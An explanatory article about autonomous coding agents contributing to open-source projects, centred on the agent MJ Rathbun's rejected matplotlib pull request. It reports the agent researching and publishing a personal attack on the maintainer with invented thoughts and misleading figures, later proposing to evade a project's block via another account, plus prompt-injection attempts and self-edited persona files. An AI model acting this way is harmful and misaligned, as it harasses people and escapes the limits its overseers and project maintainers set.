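# Autonomous AI agents submitting pull requests and public comments to open-source projects

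## How unattended coding agents reach open-source projects

An unattended coding agent is an AI system that writes software and submits it through its own accounts and tools, working in a loop with no person approving each action. Since early 2026, such agents have proposed code to open-source projects and argued in their discussion threads. One published an article attacking the volunteer who rejected its code for matplotlib, a Python plotting library. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it accounts and instructions, and can stop it.

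### How a project takes in a change

Open-source software is released under a licence that lets anyone read, copy, change and share its source code. Much everyday computing depends on it. Matplotlib alone has about 130 million downloads a month, according to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it. Anyone may change their own copy of an open-source program, but only a small group, the maintainers, decides what goes into the official version. Maintainers read bug reports, review proposed changes and look after the code they accept, often without pay.

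Most of this work happens in public on hosting sites such as GitHub. A change typically starts from an issue, an entry that reports a fault or proposes work. A contributor copies the project to their own account (a fork), starts a separate line of work there (a branch), edits the files and records the edits (a commit). They then open a pull request, a proposal to add those edits to the project's code. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a maintainer reads it, asks questions and requests changes. The exchange continues until the maintainer either merges the edits into the project or closes the pull request.

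Projects also find their next maintainers through review. LLVM, a large project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code), explains in its AI policy that maintainers often reviewed anything a newcomer sent because it showed interest from a possible long-term contributor. Many projects set aside starter issues for the same reason, usually labeled "good first issue". At LLVM, these tasks are seldom urgent and are meant to help newcomers learn the code. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that the issue the matplotlib agent picked up had this label.

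Some open-source projects have contributors sign a licence agreement, and others ask for a certificate of origin, a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code. Manita and Amari (2026) observe in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* that these documents, along with codes of conduct and review practices, all assume a legally accountable person who can vouch for where the code came from and answer questions about it. An AI agent has no legal standing to give that assurance.

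### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The agent in the matplotlib case ran on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025 and that got its current name at the end of January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the operator's own machine and connects a large language model of the operator's choice to messaging apps, files and a command line, so the model can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, reports that OpenClaw had 250,829 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) on 3 March, which made it the most-starred software project on the site, and later gives a figure of more than three million users a month.

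Moltbook, which the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched in the same weeks, is a social network where such agents post, comment and vote while people look on. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the accounts. One researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity. Counts of "agents" from early 2026 are therefore not a reliable measure of how many ran unattended.

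### One cycle of an unattended agent

The agent in the matplotlib case used the name MJ Rathbun, and its routine is unusually well documented. Its anonymous operator described the set-up in a statement that Shambaugh published, the agent kept a public blog, and OpenClaw's documentation fills in the machinery. Nobody has independently verified the statement or the blog, though the two agree on the outline. A cycle ran roughly like this:

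1. A timer wakes the agent. In the spring of 2026 OpenClaw had a "heartbeat" for this, every 30 minutes by default. The program sent the model a standing message to read a short checklist and then either act on it or reply that nothing needed attention. The operator also told MJ Rathbun to write scheduled reminders for almost everything and to manage them itself.

2. OpenClaw loads the agent's files. A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next, so the program supplies the missing history as text: a persona file, SOUL.md, which tells the agent who it is and how to behave, an operating manual, AGENTS.md, and notes from earlier sessions. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a research group at Northeastern University, likens the persona file to a constitution. It is a constitution that the agent can amend, since all of these are plain text files that it may edit.

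3. The agent checks on its earlier work. It does so through GitHub's command-line tool, gh, with which a program can do by typed command what a person does in a browser. *The Complexity of Community* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, gives the routine: list the open pull requests, see whether the tests pass, read new comments, repair failures from the test logs, and close anything older than seven days or turn it back into a draft.

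4. It looks for a project and an issue. The operator had asked for bugs in scientific software. In mid-February the candidates included two packages for finite-element simulation and one for materials science, according to another post, Rathbun's *Monitoring Open Source Contributions* (2026).

5. It forks the project, starts a branch, edits the files and commits the result.

6. It opens a pull request from its own GitHub account. A maintainer who has never heard of the agent now has something to read.

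7. On a later waking it finds the maintainer's comments and answers them with a reply, with new code or, since the operator had told it to blog often, with a post. It updates its notes and stops until the timer fires again.

OpenClaw has since turned the heartbeat from a separate feature into an ordinary scheduled job. First-time setup still creates a "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*.

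A person could have approved the agent's actions at several points in this cycle. Approval is useful when the agent is about to take up a stranger's time, which reading, copying and editing code does not do. The operator could have checked whether a project accepts contributions from agents before the agent chose it. They could also have read the change and decided whether they could defend it before the agent submitted the pull request, and reviewed each comment and blog post before the agent published it.

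OpenClaw's default instructions, in a file called *AGENTS.md*, contain a version of this check. In July 2026, some months after the matplotlib case, the file required agents to ask before posting publicly or doing "anything that leaves the machine". It also allowed them to commit and push their own changes without asking. Pushing code to GitHub sends it off the machine, so it is not obvious which rule covers a pull request. Both rules are only written instructions to the model. Nothing in the file can block a submission, and an operator can cancel either rule with a single message.

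When the agent MJ Rathbun reported a comment or a mention, its operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had asked for a blog so that they could read what the agent was doing instead of getting messages from it. Such a blog gives an operator a record of the agent's comments and posts, but only after they are public.

### Who is behind an AI-written pull request

AI-written code reaches maintainers in different ways, and a rule that suits one may not cover another. The oldest way is for a person to paste in a chatbot's output. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, Miguel de Icaza (2026), who maintains a library for building terminal programs, describes the "Promptsplainer", who copies a maintainer's review comments into a chat session and pastes back the reply. De Icaza finds this infuriating, but he notes that there is still a person involved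 whom the maintainer can coach.

In another arrangement, a project's own developers call an agent. A developer hands over a task, and the agent works on it elsewhere and returns a pull request. Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex work this way, and Willison (2025) adopted Google's term for them, "asynchronous coding agent". The developer who asked for the change knows why it exists and can discard it. Some projects restrict even this use of agents. LLVM bans agents that act in its digital spaces without human approval, such as GitHub's @claude agent, but it has made an exception for one bot that helps maintain its build files. The project council discussed and approved that bot in advance.

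An outsider's agent acting alone has no such sponsor. Nobody in the project asked for the change, and the maintainer may be the first person to read it. Manita and Amari treat this as a separate mode of contribution, in which an agent opens issues, pull requests or comments "without meaningful per-action human approval", and they warn that a policy written for people who use AI tools does not cover it. Contributors to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, found this gap in their own policy when MJ Rathbun arrived there too. One of them wrote on the mailing list that the policy assumed a responsible human, whereas "in the agent case no human will be held accountable for what it's doing". Other projects now address such agents explicitly. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that Starship, a tool for customising the command line, prohibits contributions through OpenClaw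 or "any other unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop".

Hackaday, a site for hardware and software hobbyists, pointed out in February 2026 that a person is always involved, because someone set up the agent and aimed it at the project. Shambaugh accepts that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory. In practice, he argues, a maintainer cannot find out whose computer it runs on, since OpenClaw requires no registration and Moltbook required only an unverified X account. When a maintainer posts a question in the thread, the agent answers, and the operator may never see the exchange.

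Shambaugh adds that no central party can shut such agents down, because they run on free software already copied to hundreds of thousands of personal computers. This is true of OpenClaw as a whole but somewhat overstated for a single agent. MJ Rathbun needed a GitHub account to submit anything, and according to its blog, its coding tool depended on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. GitHub or OpenRouter could have cut it off. But neither company takes part in the review, and a maintainer who receives an unwanted pull request has no direct way to reach them.

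### Minutes to write, hours to check

AI can make a contribution easier to write than to review, and unattended agents make this imbalance worse. Strategize Your Career's *Why Open Source Maintainers Are Done With AI Slop* says a contributor can now generate a plausible pull request in minutes, while the maintainer may need hours to verify it. Those figures are a software engineer's impression in a newsletter, not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound. Contributors used to have to reproduce the fault, find the relevant code, write the fix and explain it, which filtered out people who did not much care. Reviewing has not become easier to the same degree, because reviewers still have to work out what the change is for, trace the code it touches, think about unusual inputs and decide whether it fits the project's direction.

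LLVM uses the term "extractive", from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, for contributions that take more effort to review and merge than they are worth to the project. Its golden rule is that a contribution should be worth more than the time it takes to review. LLVM handled nuisance contributions for years without a formal policy, but their number grew over the course of 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the note that introduced the rule.

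When a person has to paste AI output into a contribution by hand, their patience sets some limit on how much they submit. Running an agent on a timer removes that limit. An agent that runs every 30 minutes has 48 chances a day to answer a review comment or start on another project, while the volunteer reviewing its work may have only an evening to do so.

De Icaza's experience is the best reason for optimism here. He estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI, and he says that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Before he reads each one line by line, he runs AI review tools from two companies over it at his own expense, and they catch flaws that would take him hours to trace. So reviewing can get easier too, at least for a maintainer who can pay for the tools and whose project is a manageable size. He concedes that it is harder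 for projects whose few maintainers are already overworked.

He writes that each pull request represents a real problem that a user ran into and cared enough about to fix, and his welcome also rests on that assumption. An agent that searches lists of issues for work has not run into the problems it tries to fix. De Icaza once found an example in a fork where someone had apparently set an autonomous agent on all of his open issues at once. The fork's owner never submitted the results, and when de Icaza read the commits, he found none worth merging.

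## The matplotlib pull request and the article against its reviewer

The matplotlib dispute began with a small task that Scott Shambaugh had written up for a newcomer. In GitHub issue 31130, he explained that the library could assemble some of its data a little faster by calling a different function from NumPy, the Python package that supplies matplotlib's arrays (lists and grids of numbers), and he included his own timings. On 10 February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun submitted the change as pull request 31132. Three posts followed on the agent's blog, all dated 11 February: an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, a report on the "war" with him, and an apology.

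### One function for another

The issue proposed replacing `np.column_stack` with `np.vstack().T`. A plotting library often has to turn a list of x-values and a list of y-values into a list of points, and either call can do this. The first, according to NumPy's documentation, turns each one-dimensional array into a column and puts the columns side by side. The second puts the arrays on top of each other as rows (`vstack`) and then swaps rows and columns (`.T`). With two lists of three numbers, the results agree:

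```
a = [1, 2, 3]
b = [7, 8, 9]

column_stack([a, b])   gives   [[1, 7], [2, 8], [3, 9]]
vstack([a, b])         gives   [[1, 2, 3], [7, 8, 9]]
vstack([a, b]).T       gives   [[1, 7], [2, 8], [3, 9]]
```

They stop agreeing when one of the arrays is already a grid, because `column_stack` leaves a grid as it is while `.T` turns it on its side:

```
c = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
d = [5, 6]

column_stack([c, d])   gives   [[1, 2, 5], [3, 4, 6]]
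vstack([c, d]).T       gives   [[1, 3, 5], [2, 4, 6]]
```

The last result has the right shape but the wrong numbers, so a program could keep running and draw the wrong picture. The mistake would be easier to catch if, for example, `c` had three rows of two numbers and `d` had three numbers, because `vstack` cannot stack rows of different lengths and would stop with an error.

Rathbun's first attempt hit this error. In *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a blog post dated 10 February, the agent recounted that it had written a script to replace all 52 uses of `column_stack` across 20 files and opened the pull request without testing the result locally. Matplotlib's automated build failed almost immediately. One of the replaced lines joined a grid of 19 rows and three columns to a list of 19 zeros. Rathbun then cut the change to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. In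 later posts, it gave the number of files as three.

The same post lists what the agent had learned about the two functions, and one of its rules is wrong. It gives `vstack().T` as a safe replacement when both arrays are two-dimensional. But for [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and [[5, 6], [7, 8]], `column_stack` returns [[1, 2, 5, 6], [3, 4, 7, 8]], while the replacement returns [[1, 3, 5, 7], [2, 4, 6, 8]]. An old edition of the documentation, SciPy's *numpy.column_stack*, makes a similar mistake by calling the two functions equivalent without qualification. The error may not have affected the submitted code, since the tests passed. But matplotlib asks contributors to show that they understand their changes, and if a reviewer had asked Rathbun to explain this one, it might well have given the faulty rule.

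### What "36% faster" meant

The pull request's description gave two pairs of timings, both credited to the issue. The opening of the GitHub thread, in the copy stored as Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, has them in microseconds (millionths of a second):

| Case | `column_stack` | `vstack().T` | Less time | More speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With broadcasting (NumPy first stretches the inputs to a common shape) | 36.47 | 27.67 | 24% | 32% |
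| Without broadcasting | 20.63 | 13.18 | 36% | 57% |

Rathbun called the second case "36% faster". The new call takes 13.18 microseconds instead of 20.63, which is 36% less time but makes it 57% faster. A commenter on a programming forum, nimble, noticed the error. Either percentage makes the change sound bigger than it was, since each call saves 7.45 microseconds and a program would have to make about 134,000 of them to save one second.

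The gain comes from how the numbers are arranged in memory. `column_stack` interleaves the values, writing one x, then one y, then the next x. `vstack` copies each list in a single run, and `.T` moves no data because it returns the same block of memory to be read in a different order. As nimble also noted, both the timings and this explanation came from the original issue. Shambaugh had already found and measured the improvement, so the agent's contribution was to work out where the replacement was safe and make the edits.

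### The closure and its reasons

Shambaugh closed the pull request with a short comment saying that, according to the contributor's website, it was an OpenClaw agent, and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". About 30 minutes later, according to DeepakNess in *OpenClaw bot shames a matplotlib maintainer*, Rathbun posted a link to its article in the thread. "Judge the code, not the coder," the agent wrote. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

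Accounts differ on the timing. The stored thread and NDTV's *AI Bot Tries To Publicly Shame Developer After Its Code Gets Rejected* date the pull request to Tuesday, 10 February. A report from The Register, republished in SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*, dates the closure to the same day. Edwards and Orland's *After a routine code rejection, an AI agent published a hit piece* dates the pull request to Monday, and Mossdorf's *WTF*, on the German site heise, dates the closure to Wednesday. Time zones may explain some of the differences.

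The reported intervals are consistent with each other. Moth says in *An AI Agent Got Its Code Rejected* that Shambaugh closed the pull request within 40 minutes, and DeepakNess says the agent posted the link to its article half an hour later. That puts the link at most about 70 minutes after submission. Rathbun itself said the whole episode, up to its second post, took two hours. On these figures, the agent took roughly half an hour to research Shambaugh, write about 1,100 words against him and publish them.

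Shambaugh had two reasons for closing the pull request, but his comment mentioned only the narrower one. The pull request addressed a starter issue. Matplotlib describes such issues as well documented and manageable without a deep understanding of the library's internals, and the easiest as suitable for people with little Python experience. Shambaugh later explained that writing up the issue, describing the solution and running the benchmarks took him longer than making the change himself would have. He did the extra work to give a beginner a low-stakes first contribution that had a real effect, with maintainers ready to help. He considers that effort wasted on "ephemeral AI agents".

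The broader reason was Matplotlib's policy that all new code must have a human in the loop who can demonstrate an understanding of the changes. Shambaugh links this rule to a surge of low-quality contributions made with coding agents. Someone who used an AI tool and could explain the result might satisfy the rule, at least on an issue not reserved for beginners, but an unattended agent could not satisfy it on any issue. If the closing comment had also cited this policy, the decision would have been harder to present as one reviewer's preference, though nothing suggests that the agent would have reacted differently.

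When the maintainers later discussed the idea further, they decided that the speed-up was "too fragile / machine-specific" and not worth pursuing, so they would not have merged anyone's version. They were judging Shambaugh's own proposal more than Rathbun's code. Press accounts blurred this difference. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* says the agent attacked Shambaugh "instead of improving its code", as if he had asked for improvements. Its follow-up, *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*, reports that the code "wasn't up to standard", which is not what Shambaugh wrote.

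One reader of Shambaugh's blog, posting as John, saw a contradiction: if the change was never worth merging, a human beginner would have wasted their time too, and Shambaugh could have avoided the quarrel by rejecting the code on its performance. The first point is fair, because the maintainers had offered newcomers a task before they were sure they wanted it done. The second relies on hindsight, since they reached their verdict on the speed-up after the pull request was closed. Another reader replied that a beginner whose change is turned down can still learn from the review, which is much of the purpose of a starter issue.

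### "Judge the code, not the coder"

Some people supported Rathbun's slogan. The case for it is that matplotlib's users gain from a faster library no matter who made it faster, and that tests can check a change regardless of its author. One commenter in the GitHub thread, whom Edwards and Orland quote, argued that users benefit more from an improved library than from one that reserves easy tasks for people. Rathbun was also right that the closing comment contained no technical criticism.

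The maintainers answered that they consider more than the code in a pull request. Tim Hoffmann, another matplotlib developer, explained that the project leaves easy issues open so that new developers can learn to collaborate. He also cited the growing imbalance between writing code and reviewing it. In a long reply in the GitHub thread, Shambaugh called runtime performance "just one goal among many" and named review burden, trust, communication and community health as other considerations. He pointed out that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks earlier, and that the project had designed its norms accordingly. He expected the policy to change as AI systems became more capable and reliable.

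He also argued that because matplotlib exists to show data to people, many of its tasks need a person to look at the result. This is a good reason for caution about agents that change how a plot looks, but it has little bearing on pull request 31132, which was supposed to leave every plot unchanged. Shambaugh acknowledged that many maintenance tasks do not affect the visual output.

The argument from teaching is stronger. A starter issue is also the wrong task for an experienced matplotlib developer, and Shambaugh had held back from doing this one himself. So the rule is partly about who would gain from the work, regardless of the quality of the code. Rathbun could have replied that it was a beginner too. Its post of 10 February ends with a plan to look for more starter issues "to build experience with open-source workflows", and its notes carry over from one session to the next. But those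 notes are on the operator's computer, and they give matplotlib no reason to expect that the agent will still be there next year to review other people's changes.

The slogan also leaves out the fact that maintainers who want an agent to make a find-and-replace change can run one themselves, when it suits them and with their own instructions. An outside agent doing the same job saves them little, and they have to work out what it did.

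The objection would carry more weight if an agent had submitted a correct fix for a bug that corrupted people's data. Closing that pull request unread would leave users with the bug for the sake of a policy, and "judge the code" would be good advice. Here the refusal did not harm users, because the maintainers concluded that the improvement was not worth having.

### The article about Shambaugh

Rathbun titled its article "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", with the subheading "When Performance Meets Prejudice". The agent documented its research in the second post, *Two Hours of War* (2026). Under the comment "Research the target", the post lists commands to fetch Shambaugh's GitHub profile and search for every issue and pull request he had written for matplotlib. The agent found at least seven merged performance improvements. Shambaugh says it also searched the wider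 internet for personal information and used what it found to argue that he was "better than this".

The article mixed facts that anyone could check with claims that the agent had no means of knowing:

| Claim in the article | How it compares with the record |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the pull request without finding a fault in the code. | True. His comment cited the contributor and the purpose of the issue. |
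| He does the same kind of work himself. | True as far as it goes. He had merged performance changes to his name and had proposed this one. |
| The agent's 36% improvement beat his 25%. | Misleading. Shambaugh had measured the 36% himself, and the 25% belonged to a different change. |
| The agent "carefully analyzed the codebase" and changed three files where this was provably safe. | The post of 10 February describes a blind replacement of 52 calls that broke the build, followed by a smaller change to four files. |
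| Shambaugh decided that AI agents are not welcome. | Partly true. Matplotlib's policy does exclude unattended agents, but it belongs to the project. |
| The closure had nothing to do with learning and was about control. | Unsupported. Shambaugh had prepared the issue for beginners before the agent appeared. |
| He felt threatened and insecure, and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". | A guess about motive, with no evidence behind it. |

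For the last of these claims, the agent invented a quoted thought in which Shambaugh asked himself what his value was if an AI could do this work. Shambaugh also complains that the article ignored context and presented hallucinated details as fact. Hallucinations are false statements that a language model produces as if they were true.

The article mainly accuses Shambaugh of hypocrisy, and that charge fails even if every fact about his past work is correct. It assumes that his merged changes and the agent's closed one differed only in their author, but they differed in at least two other ways. A known person could answer for Shambaugh's changes later, and the agent had taken a task prepared for a beginner. Someone who read the article first would have known about the second difference only as an excuse that the agent had already dismissed.

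The article's stated demand was that maintainers in general judge changes by their quality and accept useful work from people and AI agents alike. Shambaugh read it as an attempt to shame him into accepting the matplotlib change. In security terms, he wrote, he was the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper", meaning pressure on someone who controls what goes into software that many other programs depend on. The description fits his position better than it fits the danger, because the change was tiny and visible to everyone, and the pressure did not work.

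Shambaugh also compared the episode with blackmail, citing tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. The resemblance is loose, because Rathbun published immediately and made no demands, whereas a blackmailer offers silence in exchange for something. Both use information about a person as leverage, though Rathbun did so openly. Shambaugh worries about people more vulnerable than himself, and asks what such an agent could do with a real secret, or with a false accusation sent to a person's family.

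### The second post and the apology

*Two Hours of War* reads like a work log, with the same headings for actions, lessons and next steps as the post about the failed build, plus a section called "Counterattack". In that section, Rathbun recorded that it had written a "scathing" post, linked to it from the closed pull request and "made it a permanent public record". One lesson it listed was to fight back, and another was that "research is weaponizable", because a contributor's history can be used to expose hypocrisy.

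The post lists only technical obstacles. The agent had to type the full path to GitHub's command-line tool, it had been unsure which folder the article belonged in, and its first comment contained a faulty link, so it deleted the comment and posted a corrected one. The post does not discuss whether the article was accurate or fair. Rathbun planned to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents in support of "AI contributor rights".

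Jody Klymak, a matplotlib developer, remarked in the thread that AI agents were now doing "personal takedowns" and added, "What a world." Hoffmann urged the agent to behave and to try to understand the project's policy on generative AI. Shambaugh offered the agent "grace" and asked for the same in return, but called the article "a wholly inappropriate response to having a PR closed". He wrote that such a personal attack would normally lead to an immediate ban and that he was holding off only because the situation was new. If the agent disagreed with a decision, he said, it should first leave a comment asking for an explanation.

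He also asked AI agents not to lobby the project about its AI policy, which the maintainers were still debating among themselves. Shambaugh later said he wrote the reply mostly for future agents that would crawl the page, to help them understand how people expect contributors to behave.

Rathbun apologised in *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, and Longterm Wiki has a stored copy. The agent wrote that it had "crossed a line" and that its response was "personal and unfair". It promised to read a project's policies before contributing and to keep its replies about the work, "not the people". It also apologised in the thread.

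The apology follows Shambaugh's reply closely. He had named review burden, trust and community health among the project's goals, and the agent now gave "review burden, community goals, and trust" as good reasons for maintainers to set limits. He had recommended asking for clarification, and the agent now recommended it too. The agent had evidently taken in the reply, but language models are good at summarising corrections, and doing so does not show that the agent would behave differently next time. The agent also did not withdraw any particular claim. Someone who read the article and then the apology would learn that the tone had been wrong, but not that the comparison of 36% with 25% was meaningless or that the agent had made up Shambaugh's thoughts.

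The Register reported that the article soon disappeared from the blog, although a saved version was still readable in the site's GitHub history at the time. Edwards and Orland counted 45 comments in the thread. Some commenters tried prompt injection, writing text that a language model may mistake for new instructions. One told the agent to become a young motorcycle enthusiast from South Korea. A maintainer then locked the thread.

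On 12 February, Shambaugh wrote that the agent was still submitting changes across the open-source world. PySCF, a Python package for quantum chemistry, blocked its pull request. A later post on the agent's blog listed the block as an obstacle and suggested closing the pull request and reopening it "from a different account". That suggestion is hard to reconcile with a promise to respect the limits that maintainers set, though the post does not prove that the agent acted on it.

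### How the story spread

Shambaugh published his own account on 12 February at 16:22 UTC, and the story quickly reached readers outside programming. The video game publication PC Gamer covered it in *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that benchmarks suggested a speed improvement of roughly 36%. The agent's version of that figure, which had the wrong unit, had spread more widely than the fact that Shambaugh had taken the measurement.

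A few days into the affair, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent. He said this generally happened where people had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less where readers had come through his own post or the full GitHub thread. His estimate is an impression based on the comments he happened to see, and he had a stake in the matter. The Decoder reported in a heading that about a quarter of commenters "believe the agent", which is a different claim, since someone can think that matplotlib should accept code from AI agents without believing that Shambaugh is insecure.

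His explanation for the effect is still persuasive. The article was well crafted and emotional, and checking a claim takes far more work than making one. To learn why the comparison of percentages was misleading, for instance, a reader had to open the pull request, follow its reference to the issue and notice who had written it. Shambaugh observed that such campaigns used to target mostly public figures, partly because each one required a person's effort. Some of his readers thought he was making too much of it, and one called the article a generic "callout" post adapted to the occasion. That may be a fair description of the writing, but employers can still find a generic attack when they search for the target's name.

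Ars Technica, a long-established technology news site, then added false statements of its own. The article by Edwards and Orland included several sentences, attributed to Shambaugh's blog post, that he had not written. In one, he supposedly warned that AI agents can research people and publish "personalized narratives" about them at scale. The sentences were close enough to his views that anyone who had not read his post would not notice they were false. The article's quotations from his GitHub comments were genuine.

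Ars Technica had not contacted Shambaugh. His blog blocks AI systems from collecting its text. He guessed that someone had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool to find quotations or write the piece, that the tool could not open the page and made up plausible sentences instead, and that nobody checked them. On Friday 13 February, a staff member announced in the site's forum that Ars Technica had withdrawn the story and was investigating. The site later issued a brief statement which, in Shambaugh's words, admitted "that AI was used to fabricate these quotes".

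Shambaugh saw this as his own warning coming true. He had asked what another AI system would make of the agent's article if it searched for his name, and within about a day Ars Technica had published invented quotes attributed to him. That story had named authors and a publisher, so he could publicly ask for a correction and get one. But when he asked whoever had deployed MJ Rathbun to get in touch, even anonymously, nobody came forward for days.

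## Who wrote the matplotlib article: the agent's instructions and the evidence of autonomy

Six days after the article about Scott Shambaugh appeared, MJ Rathbun's operator posted an anonymous statement on the agent's blog. They wrote that they had neither ordered the article nor read it before it went up. Shambaugh puts the odds that this is true at 75%. The public evidence shows fairly clearly that a program wrote and posted the article, but is much weaker on whether a person told the program to.

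### The set-up the operator described

The operator called the project "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. OpenClaw ran on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files, and the agent had its own accounts. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that, as Shambaugh points out, no single company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions all protected the operator, who described no limits on what the agent could publish about other people.

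The operator gave the agent little guidance while it ran its own timers and blog. Their usual reply was "you respond, dont ask me", and most of their other messages were short questions such as "any blog updates?" or permissions such as "respond how you want". They said that their replies were five to ten words long and that they supervised the agent minimally.

The operator denied telling the agent to attack Shambaugh's GitHub profile and denied reviewing the article. Between those denials, the operator's statement, as Shambaugh quotes it, reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". A "not" is probably missing, since the rest of the statement contradicts the literal reading. When the agent later passed on the negative reactions, the operator says they told it only "you should act more professional". The operator did not explain why they kept it running for six days after the article.

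Even if the statement is accurate, it does not rule out a human prompt. An operator who habitually answers "you respond" leaves the content of the reply to the agent. If the operator sent that message again after Shambaugh closed the pull request, they could truthfully deny ordering an attack, even though the agent was acting on their message.

### The persona file and OpenClaw's default

The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw supplies a default version, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, which users can change. For those who want a sharper character, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* offers the "Molty prompt", a list of instructions that a user pastes into a chat so that the agent rewrites its own file. Much of Rathbun's file matches that prompt almost word for word:

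| Rathbun's file | Default template | Molty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | No counterpart |
| Never open with "Great question"; just answer | Skip "Great question!" and just help | Same rule as Rathbun's, without the added swear word |
| "Have strong opinions"; stop hedging and commit to a take | "Have opinions"; disagree, prefer things | Almost identical to Rathbun's |
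| "Don't stand down"; don't let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you" | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Work it out first, then ask if stuck | Same advice | No counterpart |
| One sentence if the answer fits in one | Concise when needed, thorough when it matters | Almost identical to Rathbun's |
| Call things out, swear when it fits, be funny | No counterpart | Almost identical to Rathbun's |
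| "Champion Free Speech", citing the US First Amendment | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| "Don't be an asshole. Don't leak private shit. Everything else is fair game." | Four boundaries, including "When in doubt, ask before acting externally" | Delete every rule that sounds corporate |
| "Not a slop programmer. Just be good and perfect!" | "Not a corporate drone. Not a sycophant. Just... good." | Same ending as the default |
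| These files are the agent's memory, and it may update them | Same | No counterpart |

Rathbun's file also lacks some of the cautions in the default template, which includes instructions to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and to remember that the agent is a guest in someone's life. This wording is from a copy made in July 2026, so the February version may have differed. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), a study of Moltbook posts, quotes two of the template's other principles in March: "earn trust through competence" and "private things stay private". In February, a comment on Shambaugh's blog credited to another OpenClaw agent mentioned a requirement in its own persona file "to ask before acting externally", so the caution was probably in circulation by then.

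In a later edition of its *SOUL.md template*, OpenClaw reworded the instruction to have the agent check before taking public actions "nobody asked for". That wording would have helped less in this case because the operator had asked for frequent blog posts.

Shambaugh was struck mainly by how ordinary the file is. It contains no jailbreak, meaning text written to bypass a model's safety training. He quotes a blogger, Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" and suspected that the lines about being a god and about free speech had triggered the agent's behavior. The file even had a rule against being an asshole, which the article plainly broke. Plausibly, the rule failed because its application depends on how the agent describes the situation. Once the agent had labelled the closure as prejudice, the lines about pushing back and calling things out applied directly. People who believe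 they are exposing an injustice seldom think they are being unkind, and a model trained on their writing may reproduce the pattern. Nobody has tested that explanation on this file.

### How the file could have changed

When the agent edits its persona file, later sessions start from the changed version, so a line that makes the agent blunter can influence its next edit. Shambaugh calls the possible result "value drift", a random walk that depends on where the file started and what the agent came across. The default persona file contains an invitation to make such edits and a request to tell the user about them. Rathbun's file kept both.

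The agent is only one of the possible editors of its instructions. *Autoreflection* (2026), a paper on agents that read and rewrite their own files, also lists the owner, any subagents (helpers the agent starts for a task) and an attacker using prompt injection. A plain text file does not record who wrote which line. According to Shambaugh, the operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on.

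Moltbook is a possible route. *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of behaviour on the network, reports that to join, an agent installs instructions to fetch a file from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and follow the steps in it, such as checking the feed and perhaps commenting. Text from an outside site therefore regularly enters the same working memory as the agent's own rules. That text need not come from other agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) reports that anyone with an API key (an access code for software) could post on behalf of any registered agent. This shows only that outside influence was possible, and no published record connects either line to a Moltbook post.

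The file's wording offers better clues. Shambaugh treats the lines in a typical AI style as evidence that the agent edited the file over time. The Molty prompt suggests a simpler explanation, that the operator pasted it in once and the agent rewrote the file on request. The prompt's "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so" appears in Rathbun's file as "If you're about to do something dumb, I'll say so", which looks like the agent rewording an instruction as a promise.

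This history assumes that the prompt existed by early February, but the available copy of the guide dates from May. A note in the guide corrects a version in which the file name had become a web link, which suggests that the prompt had circulated elsewhere first. If the operator used the prompt, the agent rewrote its own personality, but it did so in one step, and anyone who had read the prompt could have predicted the result.

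The three lines with no source in either OpenClaw text look more like a person's work. Two contain the mistakes "Your a" and "ammendment". The third, "Don't stand down", is the most combative line of the persona file and the only one with curly apostrophes in the copy Shambaugh published. He had noticed that the operator's statement used curly apostrophes and the agent's posts used straight ones, and inferred that someone had written the statement in a word processor. By the same reasoning, someone may have pasted "Don't stand down" into the persona file. This is weak evidence, since another of the agent's models could also have produced the curly apostrophes.

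The agent's own account leaves it unclear who wrote the file. In a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", the agent reproduced most of the file and commented, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

### Three hypotheses and their odds

Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh considered whether a person had prompted the article or the behaviour had emerged from the persona file. Afterwards, he set out three hypotheses and gave odds for each.

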